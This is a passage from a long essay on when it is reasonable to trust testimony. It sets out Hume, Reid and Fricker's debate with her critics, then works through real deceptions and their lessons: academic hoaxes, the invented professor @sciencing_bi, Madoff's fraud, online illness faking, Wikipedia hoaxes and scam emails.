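A stranger says that the last train leaves at 11:40, and you believe it without knowing anything about the stranger. If most people are honest and know the train times, your belief is probably true. Philosophers disagree about whether you are entitled to believe it. Some think you need a reason to regard the stranger as honest and well informed, and others think it is enough to have no reason for doubt.

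The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that the only reason to trust witnesses is that experience shows their reports usually match the facts. On this view, a person's word is evidence in the way dark clouds are evidence of rain. If a witness reports something extraordinary, the hearer has to weigh past experience of witnesses against that of how the world works.

Thomas Reid, a Scottish critic of Hume, replied in 1764 that people have a natural disposition to tell the truth and a matching one to believe what others tell them. Reid argued that if trust came from experience, small children would trust least, because they have the least experience. But they trust most, and learn to limit their trust when they meet liars.

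Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that the justification for believing testimony reduces to more basic sources of knowledge, such as perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists follow Reid in treating testimony as a basic source itself, as the Nyaya school of Indian philosophy did long before. Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may presume a speaker is trustworthy unless there is reason for doubt. An anti-reductionist would accept "someone told me" as a complete answer to why you believe the train leaves at 11:40. A reductionist would also want a reason to think that this person was honest and knew the timetable.

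### Trusting one speaker at a time

Hume's standard is hard to meet if it requires each of us to confirm that people generally tell the truth. You can check a report of rain by looking out the window, but to check a report about the last century you would need books or records, which are also testimony.

Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) defends a reductionism that doesn't require hearers to confirm that people in general are honest. (She is not Miranda Fricker, who wrote about testimonial injustice.) She agrees that nobody could confirm this without relying on testimony, because children acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply believing adults. But she argues that a hearer needs to know only whether the speaker is trustworthy in making this particular remark, meaning sincere and right about the subject. We can trust someone to know what they had for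 breakfast even if they are wrong about most things.

In Fricker's account, a hearer should watch the speaker throughout the conversation for signs of untrustworthiness. Most of this watching is unconscious, and it may produce only a feeling that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal". If no sign appears, the hearer may take the speaker to be sincere. On everyday matters, such as the speaker's own name or workplace, the hearer may also assume that the speaker is right. On harder subjects, the hearer needs to know something about the speaker's expertise.

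This is close to Reid's view, since both allow people to believe a stranger who shows no sign of lying. But Fricker requires the hearer to watch for such signs. She calls a right to believe without doing so "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

### The argument for watching the speaker

Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, and Graham both reconstruct Fricker's reasoning in detail. Its main steps are:

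1. False testimony is common.
2. Insincere speakers usually show their insincerity in their manner.
3. Hearers can perceive the signs.
4. Hearers who did not watch for the signs would believe too many falsehoods.
5. So a hearer who believes a speaker without watching for them is not justified.

Lies are less common than the argument suggests, and most are white lies. Graham concludes that lying is not frequent enough to cause alarm. But Fricker's premise is about false statements, which include honest mistakes, and Graham deliberately leaves mistakes aside. Suppose that 7% of statements are lies, as in the 91-day study, and that one in ten of the rest is mistaken. Someone who believed everything would be wrong about 16% of the time, more often because of mistakes than lies. So her premise may be true, but watching the speaker's manner would do little to prevent most of these errors. Fricker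 says that honest error is harder to detect than insincerity.

The second premise rests on the common belief that liars know they are doing wrong, fear discovery and let their feelings show. The evidence is against this belief, because liars and honest people behave only slightly differently. Graham adds that it doesn't fit white lies, which people tell easily and with little guilt. Honest people can also look guilty. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Desdemona is so frightened by a false accusation of adultery that her husband takes her distress as proof.

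The third premise fails too, since people who judge strangers by their manner detect lies barely better than chance. Michaelian accepts that hearers watch for signs of lying and that a few real signs exist. But watching protects hearers only if they look for the real signs, most lies come with such signs, and their verdicts follow what they notice. He doubts all three. His first doubt now seems overstated, because Hartwig and Bond later found that people judging honesty mostly respond to the right signs, but the premise still fails because those signs are weak.

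### How much watching helps

Michaelian also points out that the usual accuracy score is the wrong test of Fricker's theory, because a hearer who decides that a speaker is lying doesn't form a belief from what the speaker said. To find out whether watching speakers leads to true beliefs, we need to know how many of the speakers that hearers judge honest really are. He uses averages from earlier experiments, in which people believed 77.9% of truths and 65.1% of lies. If half the statements are lies, about 54% of those the hearer believes are honest, compared with 50% for someone who believes everything.

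Here is the same calculation for 1,000 statements, of which 70 are lies:

| | Believes everything | Watches for signs of lying |
|---|---|---|
| Truths believed | 930 | 724 |
| Lies believed | 70 | 46 |
| Share of believed statements that are honest | 93% | 94% |

The watchful hearer avoids 24 lies but misses 206 truths, and the remaining beliefs are only slightly more likely to come from honest speakers. Both hearers do well because most speakers are honest. Michaelian concludes that watching is about as good as blind trust, and that the reliability of both depends on how often people lie.

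Michaelian also applies a stricter test called sensitivity, which a belief passes if the hearer would not have held it had it been false. Even a watchful hearer believes about 65% of lies, so their beliefs usually fail this test, however honest the people around them are. Michaelian thinks knowledge requires sensitivity and justification requires reliability, so beliefs based on testimony could often be justified without being knowledge. He thinks the outlook is somewhat better than this, though, because people outside the laboratory have other ways of discovering lies.

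The fourth premise, that hearers who don't watch for lies would believe too many falsehoods, is doubtful for any one person. If watching removes only 24 lies in 1,000 statements, stopping can't do much harm. The premise might be true if everybody stopped watching and liars no longer feared discovery, but a single hearer could leave the checking to others, like the buyers who never check a bicycle's brakes.

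Fricker makes this problem worse by arguing that we may trust people who seem sincere because nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere. In the table, 94% of statements that seem sincere are honest, compared with 93% of all statements. The support for believing a statement that seems sincere therefore comes almost entirely from the honesty of speakers in general. If 94% is enough to justify belief, it is hard to see why 93% is not.

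### What Fricker says in reply

In a 2012 paper, Joseph Shieber also used the deception experiments against Fricker. Fricker replies in *Unreliable Testimony* that a method can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another. People whose eyesight was tested in a room full of holograms and trick mirrors would make many mistakes, but this would not show that eyesight is unreliable elsewhere. She imagines a teenager, Ella, whose friends rarely lie and blush when they do, so she can tell when they are lying. When Ella moves to a school full of practised liars, the same skill no longer works.

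Fricker suspects that experiments are like Ella's new school or the room full of tricks. Students paid by a researcher to lie are not deceiving anyone in bad faith, for their own gain and in fear of discovery, so they may not show the usual signs of lying. Graham answers with Levine's cheating game, in which students lied by choice. When 127 other students judged recordings of the interviews, they correctly identified 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the false ones. Graham also cites a field study of encounters between police and citizens, in which smiling, averted eyes and other supposedly suspicious behaviour did not reliably indicate involvement in crime. In the experiments, even people who have known each other for a long time detect lies only slightly better than chance, which makes Ella's success with her old friends doubtful.

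Fricker is still right that reliability depends on the setting, and Michaelian's calculation relies on the same principle. But her reply doesn't establish that insincerity is usually noticeable.

Her other main reply is that hearers outside the laboratory can judge a speaker by much more than manner. They may know the speaker's record, role and possible motives. A shop assistant has little reason to lie about whether your shoe size is in stock, while someone selling a worn-out bicycle has an obvious reason to lie about its brakes. Fricker adds that a hearer can take a statement "with a pinch of salt" rather than believe it outright or reject it.

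This reply largely holds up. Context does help people judge honesty, and most important lies come to light through evidence other than the liar's manner. Graham accepts that such evidence can justify belief but objects that it often comes from other people's testimony and isn't always available. These objections are less damaging to Fricker than they may seem, because her 1994 theory lets a hearer rely on other people's testimony as long as the grounds don't depend on the speaker's own word. In a note to that paper, Fricker also says it is "clearly false" that hearers always have evidence for trusting a speaker.

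She must then accept that some ordinary beliefs are unjustified. The match whose date was cancelled could not see or hear the sender, had no record of the sender's honesty and could not rule out a motive to lie. If the sister really was visiting, an anti-reductionist would say the match was entitled to believe the message. Fricker's reply suggests that the match should have believed it only tentatively.

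Fricker accepts such results. She says that philosophers need not approve of people's present habits, and that hearers may have to learn to be more discriminating. Her position is consistent, but it gives up much of her original argument, which was meant to show that ordinary people can already tell whom to trust by paying attention. It is also poor advice if hearers can judge only by a speaker's manner, because they would reject far more truths than lies.

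Fricker's reminder about honest mistakes also still holds. Shieber cited research in which people put more trust in someone dressed as a doctor or a guard, whether or not the person was competent. Fricker thinks it is sensible to judge competence by dress where impostors are rare and medical schools train their students properly. A mechanic's oily overalls are good evidence of competence for the same reason.

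### Two deceptions in academic life

*In Trust We Trust* (Levy, 2022) asks whether people should become less trusting after a serious deception and discusses two cases from academic life.

In 2017 and 2018, Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 hoax papers and sent them to academic journals. They targeted "grievance studies", their name for fields such as gender studies and critical race theory that examine how particular groups suffer discrimination. They wanted to show that journals in these fields would publish weak or even meaningless work that suited the journals' politics. One accepted paper argued that dogs take part in rape culture, another that bodybuilding should have a category for fat competitors, and a third that men could become less prejudiced against transgender people by using sex toys on themselves.

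The hoaxers had planned to continue into 2019 but stopped early when reporters and the journal *Gender, Place, and Culture* tried to confirm one supposed author's identity. By then journals had accepted seven papers and rejected six, and the rest were still under submission. The journals retracted the accepted papers they had already published, and the hoaxers withdrew the others.

The seven acceptances are less impressive given the number of attempts. According to Levy, the hoaxers made 48 submissions, counting each paper once for every journal they sent it to, so about 15% succeeded. Editors rejected all the early submissions without sending them to reviewers. The hoaxers had some success only after rewriting papers in response to criticism, which may have improved the papers. Except with papers that contained invented data, the hoaxers also did better at less influential journals.

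The second case began in July 2020, when BethAnn McLaughlin, a neuroscientist and campaigner against sexual harassment, announced on Twitter that a fellow academic had died of COVID-19. The academic was known only by her account name, @sciencing_bi. She had described herself as an anthropology professor of Hopi descent at Arizona State University, and was supposedly anonymous because she didn't have a permanent post. She had blamed her illness on classes that she said the university made her teach in person.

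Her followers were shocked, and many were angry with the university. The story was discredited almost at once, and McLaughlin admitted under pressure that she had invented @sciencing_bi.

People then recalled several warning signs. The account had used stock photographs to illustrate its owner's supposed activities. It had asked for donations through McLaughlin's payment account and linked to a document connected with her Google account. When someone asked one of the two women a question, the other sometimes answered. Some people already had doubts about McLaughlin, who faced accusations of bullying younger scientists and women of colour in an organization she had founded. Michael Eisen, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that "we should have known". He apologized for promoting the account and for not supporting the women who had expressed doubts about McLaughlin.

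### Levy's argument for continuing to trust

Levy thinks Eisen was wrong to say this, and that people acted responsibly when they believed the hoaxers and McLaughlin. He begins with how much academics depend on one another. One paper about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have checked all the others' work. Even a scientist who spent all their time checking other people's results could check only a tiny fraction of those they rely on.

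Levy then argues that deliberate checking destroys trust. If you ask a friend to look after your children and install cameras to watch her, she can fairly say that you don't trust her. Unconscious watchfulness doesn't destroy trust, and Levy's argument depends on it to alert people when something is wrong. But he thinks people can't deliberately increase it without also becoming consciously suspicious.

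Levy also doesn't think people can easily become just a little more suspicious. Most behaviour has both an innocent and a sinister interpretation, and a suspicious person starts to prefer the sinister one. A colleague's friendliness begins to look manipulative, and a small inconsistency like a lie. Because most people are honest, Levy expects greater suspicion to exclude more honest speakers than frauds. He expects it to be especially unfair to members of disadvantaged groups, whom prejudiced hearers already believe too little. He concludes that people in academic networks that work well should keep trusting by default until fraud is so common that trust does more harm than good.

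Experiments give only limited support to his fear that a little suspicion will grow out of control. Suspicion makes people doubt honest speakers more often, but even highly suspicious judges in the study of couples still tended to believe their partners. They judged them in a single session, however, and suspicion might grow over months of reading someone's posts.

His defence also only partly covers the journal reviewers. Levy borrows a distinction between claims that an author argues for and claims that readers have to accept on the author's word. Reviewers usually have to trust authors about who they are and what data they collected, but they can judge an argument for themselves. A reviewer who believed invented observations of dogs may have done nothing wrong, but one who accepted a bad argument about them made a mistake unrelated to trust. Levy leaves open whether the journals' standards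 were too low.

### What the warning signs were worth

The warning signs around @sciencing_bi are the most serious problem for Levy, since ignoring such signs would be gullible. Levy replies that the signs look clear only in hindsight. A professor hiding from her employer might well use stock photographs and collect money through someone else's account. McLaughlin claimed to be in a relationship with @sciencing_bi, which would explain why McLaughlin was the go-between and why each sometimes answered for the other.

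A sign is evidence that an account is fake only if it is more likely to appear when the account is fake than when it is real. Levy thinks these four signs were arguably as likely either way. Suppose instead that each was three times as likely if the account was fake. If the signs were independent, all four together would be 81 times as likely (3⁴). If one such account in 1,000 were fake, the signs would raise the chance that this one was fake to about 7.5%. If one in 100 were fake, they would raise it to 45%.

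Even these figures probably overstate the evidence, because the signs weren't independent. If a real professor had let her partner manage her affairs, that one arrangement would explain the donations, the document and the shared answers. Many followers had probably noticed none of these signs, and even one who noticed them all could reasonably have continued to believe in her.

Levy's defence is weaker for people who had heard the complaints about McLaughlin. They were about bullying, not invented professors, so they were only indirect evidence against the account. But McLaughlin was one of the few people who claimed to know who @sciencing_bi was, so doubts about her character were a reason to want other evidence. The complaints were also testimony, and someone who trusted by default should have taken the women who made them seriously, so Eisen's failure to support them was hardly a case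 of trusting too much.

The announcement of the death also made checking easier and more important. People were now blaming a university for a death from a named cause, and the university could check whether one of its professors had died. In both of Levy's cases, specific questions about one person's identity helped to expose the deception, and people could ask them without becoming suspicious of academics in general.

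### How to tell when fraud is pervasive

Levy doesn't say how much fraud would be too much, but the threshold formula from the discussion of wrongful doubt gives a rough answer. If believing a fake professor does as much harm as doubting a real one, default trust is better until half of such accounts are fake. If believing a fake does four times as much harm, the limit is 20%.

The number of fakes is hard to estimate because, as with insurance fraud, the discovered cases are a poor guide to the total. Levy expects people's unconscious watchfulness to adjust by itself as they encounter more fraud. He notes that most academics have already learned to distrust emails from unfamiliar journals.

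But people can learn from fraud only if they discover it. The hoaxers wanted to embarrass the journals publicly, so they needed people to find out. McLaughlin drew attention to the professor she had invented by announcing the professor's death. If a fake professor kept posting quietly, or an author invented data to get a promotion, people might never discover the fraud and learn to be more careful. Default trust could then continue long after Levy's condition for ending it had been met.

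Random checks would give better evidence. A group of journals could verify the authors' identities and ask for the original data behind 200 randomly chosen papers. If all 200 passed, the journals could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of their papers were frauds of a kind the checks would catch. Reviewers could keep trusting authors, and authors would have no reason to feel singled out. Anonymous accounts would be harder to check this way, because checking could expose people who have good reasons to hide.

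### Justified, reliable and blameless

A hearer's belief can be justified without being reliable, and the hearer can be blameless for a belief that is neither. A belief is justified if the hearer has good enough grounds for it, and reliable if the hearer formed it in a way that usually leads to true beliefs in that setting. A hearer is blameless if nobody could fairly criticize them for holding the belief.

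An example of Fricker's shows that someone can be justified in believing a speaker even when that trust is unreliable. Cyril's wife, Maud, often works late, but she has recently begun an affair and sometimes comes home late from seeing her lover. Either way, she tells Cyril that she was at the office. She lies well and has always been honest before, so Cyril believes her, and he is justified and blameless every time. His trust is also fairly reliable if Maud is usually at work, but if she is nearly always with her lover, he is wrong on most of those nights, although his grounds for believing her are just as good.

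Fricker thinks Cyril knows where Maud was on the nights she really was working, even though he would have believed her if she had lied. Fricker therefore suggests that a true belief can be knowledge if it comes from a generally reliable source, even when that source might easily have misled the hearer on this occasion. The hearer must still believe responsibly, but no longer needs to be able to detect every lie they might easily have been told. This brings Fricker much closer to her critics.

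Small children are blameless when they believe their parents, and their beliefs are reliable if the parents are truthful and well informed. They are not yet justified by the standard in *Against Gullibility*, because they don't understand that a speaker might be wrong, but Reid would not require that understanding for justification.

When Eisen said "we should have known", he was blaming himself and others for believing in @sciencing_bi. Most of her followers didn't deserve that blame, since they had ordinary grounds for believing in a colleague and few signs that she was invented. Eisen had a better reason to apologize to the women whose doubts he had not supported.

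## Which fabrications are believed

The invented professor @sciencing_bi was hard to doubt because academics rarely invent colleagues, outsiders could not easily check who an anonymous professor was, and questioning a woman who said she was seriously ill would have seemed cruel. More generally, fabrications should succeed most often where lies are rare, the liar has no visible motive, checking is hard, and doubting an honest person would be harmful or cruel.

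Hearers have little reason for suspicion when lies are rare or motives are hidden. If they do suspect a lie, they can't confirm it when checking is hard, and they need stronger suspicions before they act if doubting the speaker could have bad consequences.

### Fraud where most people are honest

Dan Davies, who wrote *Lying for Money*, a book about financial fraud, noticed that fraud can flourish where business is mostly honest. CrimeReads' *The Canadian Paradox* contrasts Canada with Greece. People in Canada can usually rely on strangers, yet a *Forbes* writer nicknamed Vancouver the "Scam Capital of the World". Greeks trust strangers much less, but Greek shipowners regularly agree deals worth millions of dollars on a handshake.

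INTHEBLACK's *The upside of commercial fraud* (2019) reports Davies's explanation that Canadian investors are used to trusting strangers, while the shipowners deal only with people they know well. A stranger with a false prospectus could therefore find buyers in Vancouver but not among the shipowners.

A trusting country can therefore have more frauds even if each deal is safer. Suppose investors in one country buy shares from 10,000 strangers a year, 1% of whom are frauds, while investors in a warier country buy from 200, 10% of whom are frauds. The trusting country has 100 frauds a year and the wary one has 20, although each purchase in the trusting country is a tenth as risky.

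Davies thinks the extra fraud is worth accepting, because people who do business only with family and old friends have few partners to choose from, so their businesses stay small. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on Davies’ “Lying for Money” (2018)* adds that large frauds were rare before the 19th century, when businesses could rarely exist independently of their founders.

The paradox is based on a comparison of two groups rather than a measurement of fraud across many countries. Vancouver's bad reputation came largely from its stock exchange, so lax rules may explain it as much as trusting investors do. Shipowners who cheat each other may also settle privately, in which case outsiders would never hear about it.

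### Madoff and the checks nobody finished

Davies, quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Financial Fraud* (2018), argues that fraudsters exploit weak checks, not greed or fear. Many large frauds would have ended early if someone had confirmed all the facts, but there are far too many to confirm.

Bernard Madoff, a well-known Wall Street trader, claimed to earn steady profits for investors by trading shares and options. He was really running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. When Madoff confessed in December 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which is supposed to protect investors, had been receiving warnings about his business for 16 years.

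*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), given to the Senate by the SEC's inspector general, describes how the commission failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. The SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff. One, submitted in three versions between 2000 and 2005, eventually listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never asked an independent third party to confirm that Madoff was trading.

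The SEC came close to catching Madoff several times. In 1992 its staff wanted records from the clearing house that tracks who owns which shares, but they got them from Madoff instead. In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices were examining him at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. Examiners in the first office drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. An official in the second wrote to a financial institution that Madoff said he used for his trades. It replied that his account had shown no activity in the period in question, and the official did nothing about it.

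On another occasion, SEC staff asked Madoff for his account number at the clearing house but never checked it with the clearing house. Madoff had thought it was "the end game, over" and expected the SEC to shut him down the following Monday, according to CNNMoney's *SEC investigation* (2009).

Madoff's case only partly fits the prediction, because the people responsible for checking could have done it easily. They left the checks unfinished because they found the accusation hard to believe. Kotz told senators that junior staff had been "too trusting" of a powerful man, The Washington Times (2009) reported. Madoff had served on SEC advisory committees, and Davies observes that people of high status usually get the benefit of the doubt. When examiners caught him in contradictions, they often just asked him to explain and accepted implausible answers.

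The staff also had less reason to check than someone buying a second-hand bicycle, who pays for the repairs if the seller lied. If an examiner skipped a check, investors bore the loss.

Warnings are easier to recognize after a confession, and a fair judgement of the staff would consider how many equally detailed complaints about other firms were wrong. But the staff didn't need to believe the complaint to act on it. If an enquiry cost $10,000 of staff time and a fraud on this scale would cost investors $10 billion, it was worthwhile to enquire even if the chance of fraud was only one in a million.

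### Invented illness online

Some people pretend to be ill to get care and attention, which doctors call Munchausen syndrome. In *Munchausen by Internet* (2000), the psychiatrist Marc Feldman described four online cases, in which people told support groups false stories about illness or crisis.

People who faked illness once had to study it and go from one emergency room to another, as Feldman explains in Nautilus' *Sick for Attention*. Online, they can stay at home and type, and nobody can examine them. If someone becomes suspicious, the faker can log out, choose another name or illness, and find a new group, according to a magazine article quoted in The Dish's *Symptoms May Include Lying* (2012).

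The motive is also hard to see. Feldman found that these people wanted attention, sympathy, a way to express anger, or control over others. Group members looking for fraud would probably watch for requests for money instead. Wanting sympathy isn't evidence of lying, because honest patients want it too.

Above all, expressing doubt can be cruel. Suppose that rejecting someone who really is dying does 20 times as much harm as comforting a fake for an evening. A member should then express doubt only if the chance of a lie is above 20/21, or about 95%. According to Feldman, even doctors who recognize a fake often say nothing and send the patient to somebody else, because they fear a lawsuit or a reputation for insensitivity.

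A fake who takes up months of a group's time does much more harm than one who takes up an evening, so the case for doubt gets stronger as the deception continues. Other members may also rely on invented medical information when making decisions about their own health. The harm of doubting someone depends on how people express their doubt. HealthyPlace's *Munchausen by Internet* recommends that a few established members question the person privately and gently, which would hurt an honest patient far less than a public accusation.

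Fakers seldom confess when asked such questions. They usually respond with vehement denial, which is a poor clue because an honest patient would probably be just as upset. They then tend to disappear from the group. Some blame the other members, for instance by saying they would not have had to invent stories if the group had been more supportive, according to Relias Media's *Online Support Groups*.

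Comparing posts over time gives better clues. A web page also called *Munchausen by Internet* lists several, such as new crises that occur when other members are getting attention, and supposed relatives who write exactly like the patient. The matching writing style is the stronger clue, because a real patient can have repeated crises but two people seldom write identically.

Four cases are enough to show how this kind of deception works, but not how common it is. Feldman says it is "way, way more common" than Munchausen syndrome ever was offline. That may well be true, since faking an illness online takes little effort, but nobody knows how many members of support groups are lying.

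### Why people believe warnings more readily than promises

Disbelieving a true warning can be dangerous, so warnings should be easier to fake than promises. If someone says that some berries are poisonous and you wrongly believe it, you miss a snack, but if you wrongly doubt it, you could die. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* (Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete, 2014) compares this with a smoke detector, which should err toward false alarms because burnt toast is a much smaller problem than an undetected fire. According to the paper, there is no such consistent imbalance for claims about benefits, since believing a false promise may do more or less harm than doubting a true one.

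To test whether people believe warnings more readily than good news, researchers described the same facts both ways. For instance, a fact about a drug could become a warning that 3% of patients suffer a side effect or good news that 97% benefit without one. In the first experiment, 202 American volunteers read statements that supposedly came from the news and rated how likely each was to be true, from 1 to 7. The warnings averaged 4.74 and the good news 4.34. In a second experiment with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16.

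People who saw the world as dangerous were more inclined to believe the warnings, but the relationship was very weak. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who believes every warning will come to think the world is dangerous.

Fessler and colleagues then looked at false stories that had spread widely. Seven students read 220 urban legends from popular websites and noted whether each described a hazard, a benefit or both. They marked hazards about three times as often as benefits. In a sample of 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, hazards outnumbered benefits by about 1.5 to 1.

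The experiments are better evidence about belief than the urban legends are. A legend may spread because it is exciting or easy to remember, whether or not people believe it, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these influences. But in the experiments, the difference was less than half a point on a seven-point scale, so a warning has only a modest advantage.

Motive may also explain part of the preference for warnings in ordinary life. Someone who promises you a profit is often selling something, while someone who warns you usually seems to gain nothing. A fraudster who writes that a thief has broken into your bank account may be believed both because the message is a warning and because the sender seems to gain nothing from it. The experiments didn't test this, because none of the statements came from someone trying to cheat the reader.

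### How imitations depend on the real thing

Biologists have a simple account of how fakes exploit honest signals. Wasps have yellow and black stripes and can sting, so a bird that has tried to eat one learns to avoid striped insects. Hoverflies can't sting, but many have similar stripes, so birds avoid them too. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates, who described it in butterflies in 1862. In this example, the wasp is the model, the hoverfly is the mimic and the bird is the dupe.

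The mimic's protection depends on how common its model is. Suppose a bird gains one unit of food from eating a hoverfly, and a wasp sting does ten units of harm. If the bird can't tell the two insects apart, it should avoid both as long as hoverflies make up less than 10/11 of the total, or about 91%. Above that share, the bird gains more from the meals than it loses from the stings, so the stripes protect neither insect. Each additional hoverfly brings the population closer to that point.

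The woman at the railway station who asks for £20 is in a similar position. With the costs assumed earlier, a passer-by should help unless more than 71% of such stories are false. So for every hundred travellers who really have lost their purses, there can be up to 250 impostors before helping becomes the wrong choice. If there are more, a passer-by should refuse everyone who asks, which leaves the honest travellers stranded.

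The sociologist Diego Gambetta applied this model to people in *Deceptive mimicry in humans* (2005). People can't see trustworthiness, so they look for signs of it, which dishonest people copy. A mimic will do best with signs that are easy to copy and that honest people often display. Gambetta and Heather Hamill studied how taxi drivers in Belfast and New York decide which passengers are safe. Drivers can't see whether a passenger intends to rob them, but they can see the passenger's age and clothes, and a robber would find it much harder to look 70 than to put on a suit.

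Some signals, like the peacock's tail, are almost impossible to fake. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier gives the example of gazelles that jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which only a gazelle fit enough to outrun the dogs can do.

### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

Anyone with an account can create a Wikipedia article, so a hoaxer can easily copy the appearance of a genuine one. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoax articles about people, events and other things that didn't exist. Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have checked new articles, usually within an hour, in a process called patrol. An editor who suspects a hoax flags the article, and others then discuss whether to delete it.

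Volunteers flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol and 92% within a day. About 1% lasted more than a year, but a hoax that survived its first day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. Hoaxes that lasted a week had a median of three views a day, although 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views in total. An article about an invented "Bicholim conflict" was so elaborate that editors gave it a "good article" rating, which it kept for five years.

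The researchers compared several kinds of article, shown in the table below. "Lasting hoaxes" are those that survived for at least a month and averaged at least five views a day.

| | Ordinary articles | Lasting hoaxes | Hoaxes caught during patrol | Real articles wrongly flagged as hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 | 81 |
| Average share of the page that is plain text | 58% | 71% | 92% | 81% |
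| Median links to other Wikipedia articles | 12 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Author had registered within the past hour | 3% | 25% | 60% | 25% |

Lasting hoaxes have more links, tables and other formatting than the hoaxes that volunteers catch at once, so they look more like typical Wikipedia articles. They also look more like typical articles than the real ones that editors wrongly flag. Appearance therefore seems to be one reason editors miss a careful hoax that resembles an experienced editor's work, or flag a newcomer's clumsy article about a real radio station. Demeanour contributes to similar mistakes when people judge speakers.

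Hoaxers find it harder to imitate an article's connections with the rest of Wikipedia. Other pages usually mention a real subject long before it has its own article. Of the ordinary articles with an earlier mention, three-quarters were first mentioned more than a year before they were created, compared with 35% of the lasting hoaxes. For 24% of the lasting hoaxes, the first mention appeared less than an hour before the article. Anonymous users added many of these mentions, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that these users were often the hoaxers, preparing for their articles.

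The researchers tested how well ordinary readers spot hoaxes by showing them pairs of articles, one real and one a lasting hoax, and asking which was the hoax. They matched each hoax with a real article of similar length and appearance and told readers not to search the web. Across 3,200 judgements, readers were right 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Picking the hoax from a pair is easier than judging whether a single article is a hoax. If readers' impressions follow bell curves, 66% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single articles when half of them are hoaxes. Someone reading Wikipedia normally would probably do worse still, because hardly any of its articles are hoaxes and nobody has suggested that the one they are reading might be.

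Readers were too suspicious of short articles and articles with few links. The hoaxes they found hardest to spot were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest ones. A computer program that also used the author's history and the article's connections was right on 86% of the same pairs. When the researchers limited it to the articles' appearance, it was right only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. To spot a well-made hoax, readers should therefore spend less time studying the page and more time checking who wrote it and what other sources say.

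### Why some scams are absurd

Many scam emails tell ridiculous stories, which is strange if successful fakes look genuine. Typically, a stranger offers the reader a share of a stolen fortune in Nigeria, then later asks for money to cover supposed expenses. Many people know that such emails are scams. In an online collection of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries.

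Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, offers an explanation in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to days or weeks of correspondence. Most people who reply to a believable email will realize it is a scam before they pay. These people are false positives for the scammer, who mistook them for victims and wasted time on them.

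Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the scammer's gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of corresponding with someone who doesn't pay. Corresponding with everyone is profitable only if:

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

This has the same form as the hearer's threshold for doubt, because the scammer also has to decide whom to take seriously. If one person in 100 would pay, the scammer profits only if each success brings in more than 99 times the cost of a failure. If only one in 10,000 would pay, each success must bring in more than 9,999 times that cost.

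A ridiculous story helps a scammer because it puts off people who would not have paid. Suppose a scammer emails a million people, 100 of whom would pay. Each payer is worth £2,000, and pursuing someone who doesn't pay costs £20.

| | Believable email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Payers who reply | 80 | 40 |
| Other people who reply | 9,920 | 260 |
| Gain from payers | £160,000 | £80,000 |
| Cost of other replies | £198,400 | £5,200 |
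| Result | £38,400 loss | £74,800 profit |

The scammer makes money with the absurd email, even though it brings in half as many victims as the believable one, which loses money. If each failed correspondence cost less than about £8, the scammer would earn more with the believable email.

People who would pay a scammer are so rare that most of them escape. Herley considers a scammer who gains 100 times as much from a payer as he loses on a failure, and who can identify payers as accurately as the National Research Council's imaginary polygraph identified spies. If one person in 100,000 would pay, a population of 200 million contains 2,000 potential victims. The scammer profits most by pursuing only about 80 of them, because finding the rest would mean corresponding with too many people who wouldn't pay.

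One possible defence against scams is to waste scammers' time. Scam-baiters do this by replying to scammers and pretending to be interested. They are mimics too, with the scammer as the dupe. If enough people did this, some scams would stop being profitable.

Herley's argument is a model, and Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out its main weakness, a lack of data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails because the format is cheap and familiar, and earn little from them, while more skilled scammers make more money with believable stories. To test the explanation, researchers would need to know how many people replied to each kind of email and how many of them paid.

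Scam emails with absurd stories are a poor guide to how most people are fooled, even if scammers don't choose those stories on purpose. The emails work only on people who overlook obvious warning signs, so their victims are gullible in the strict sense. Madoff's investors, by contrast, had much better reasons to trust him.

### Whether mass persuasion usually fails

Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than most of us think, and that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by politicians, religious leaders or advertisers. People usually need a good argument or a trusted source before they change their minds. In experiments, people who hear a good argument almost always shift their views in the right direction, though often not very far.

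Mercier adds that false stories often justify what people already wanted to do. Every society that has introduced vaccination has had people who opposed it, for varying reasons. In Britain two centuries ago, some feared that inoculation would turn them into cows. Elsewhere people have said that vaccines cause infertility or AIDS, and recently many in the West have blamed them for autism. If any one of these stories caused the opposition, few people should oppose vaccination where nobody tells that story. Mercier thinks the cause is an older and more widespread unease about injecting a healthy child with something related to a disease.

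Mercier also distinguishes between intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, and reflective beliefs, which often don't. If his wife says she will be at home tonight, he plans his evening accordingly. Someone who says the earth is flat may mostly enjoy the company of others who say so, and may still trust a pilot to find the way to Australia. A survey that doesn't separate the two kinds of belief will exaggerate the influence of false claims.

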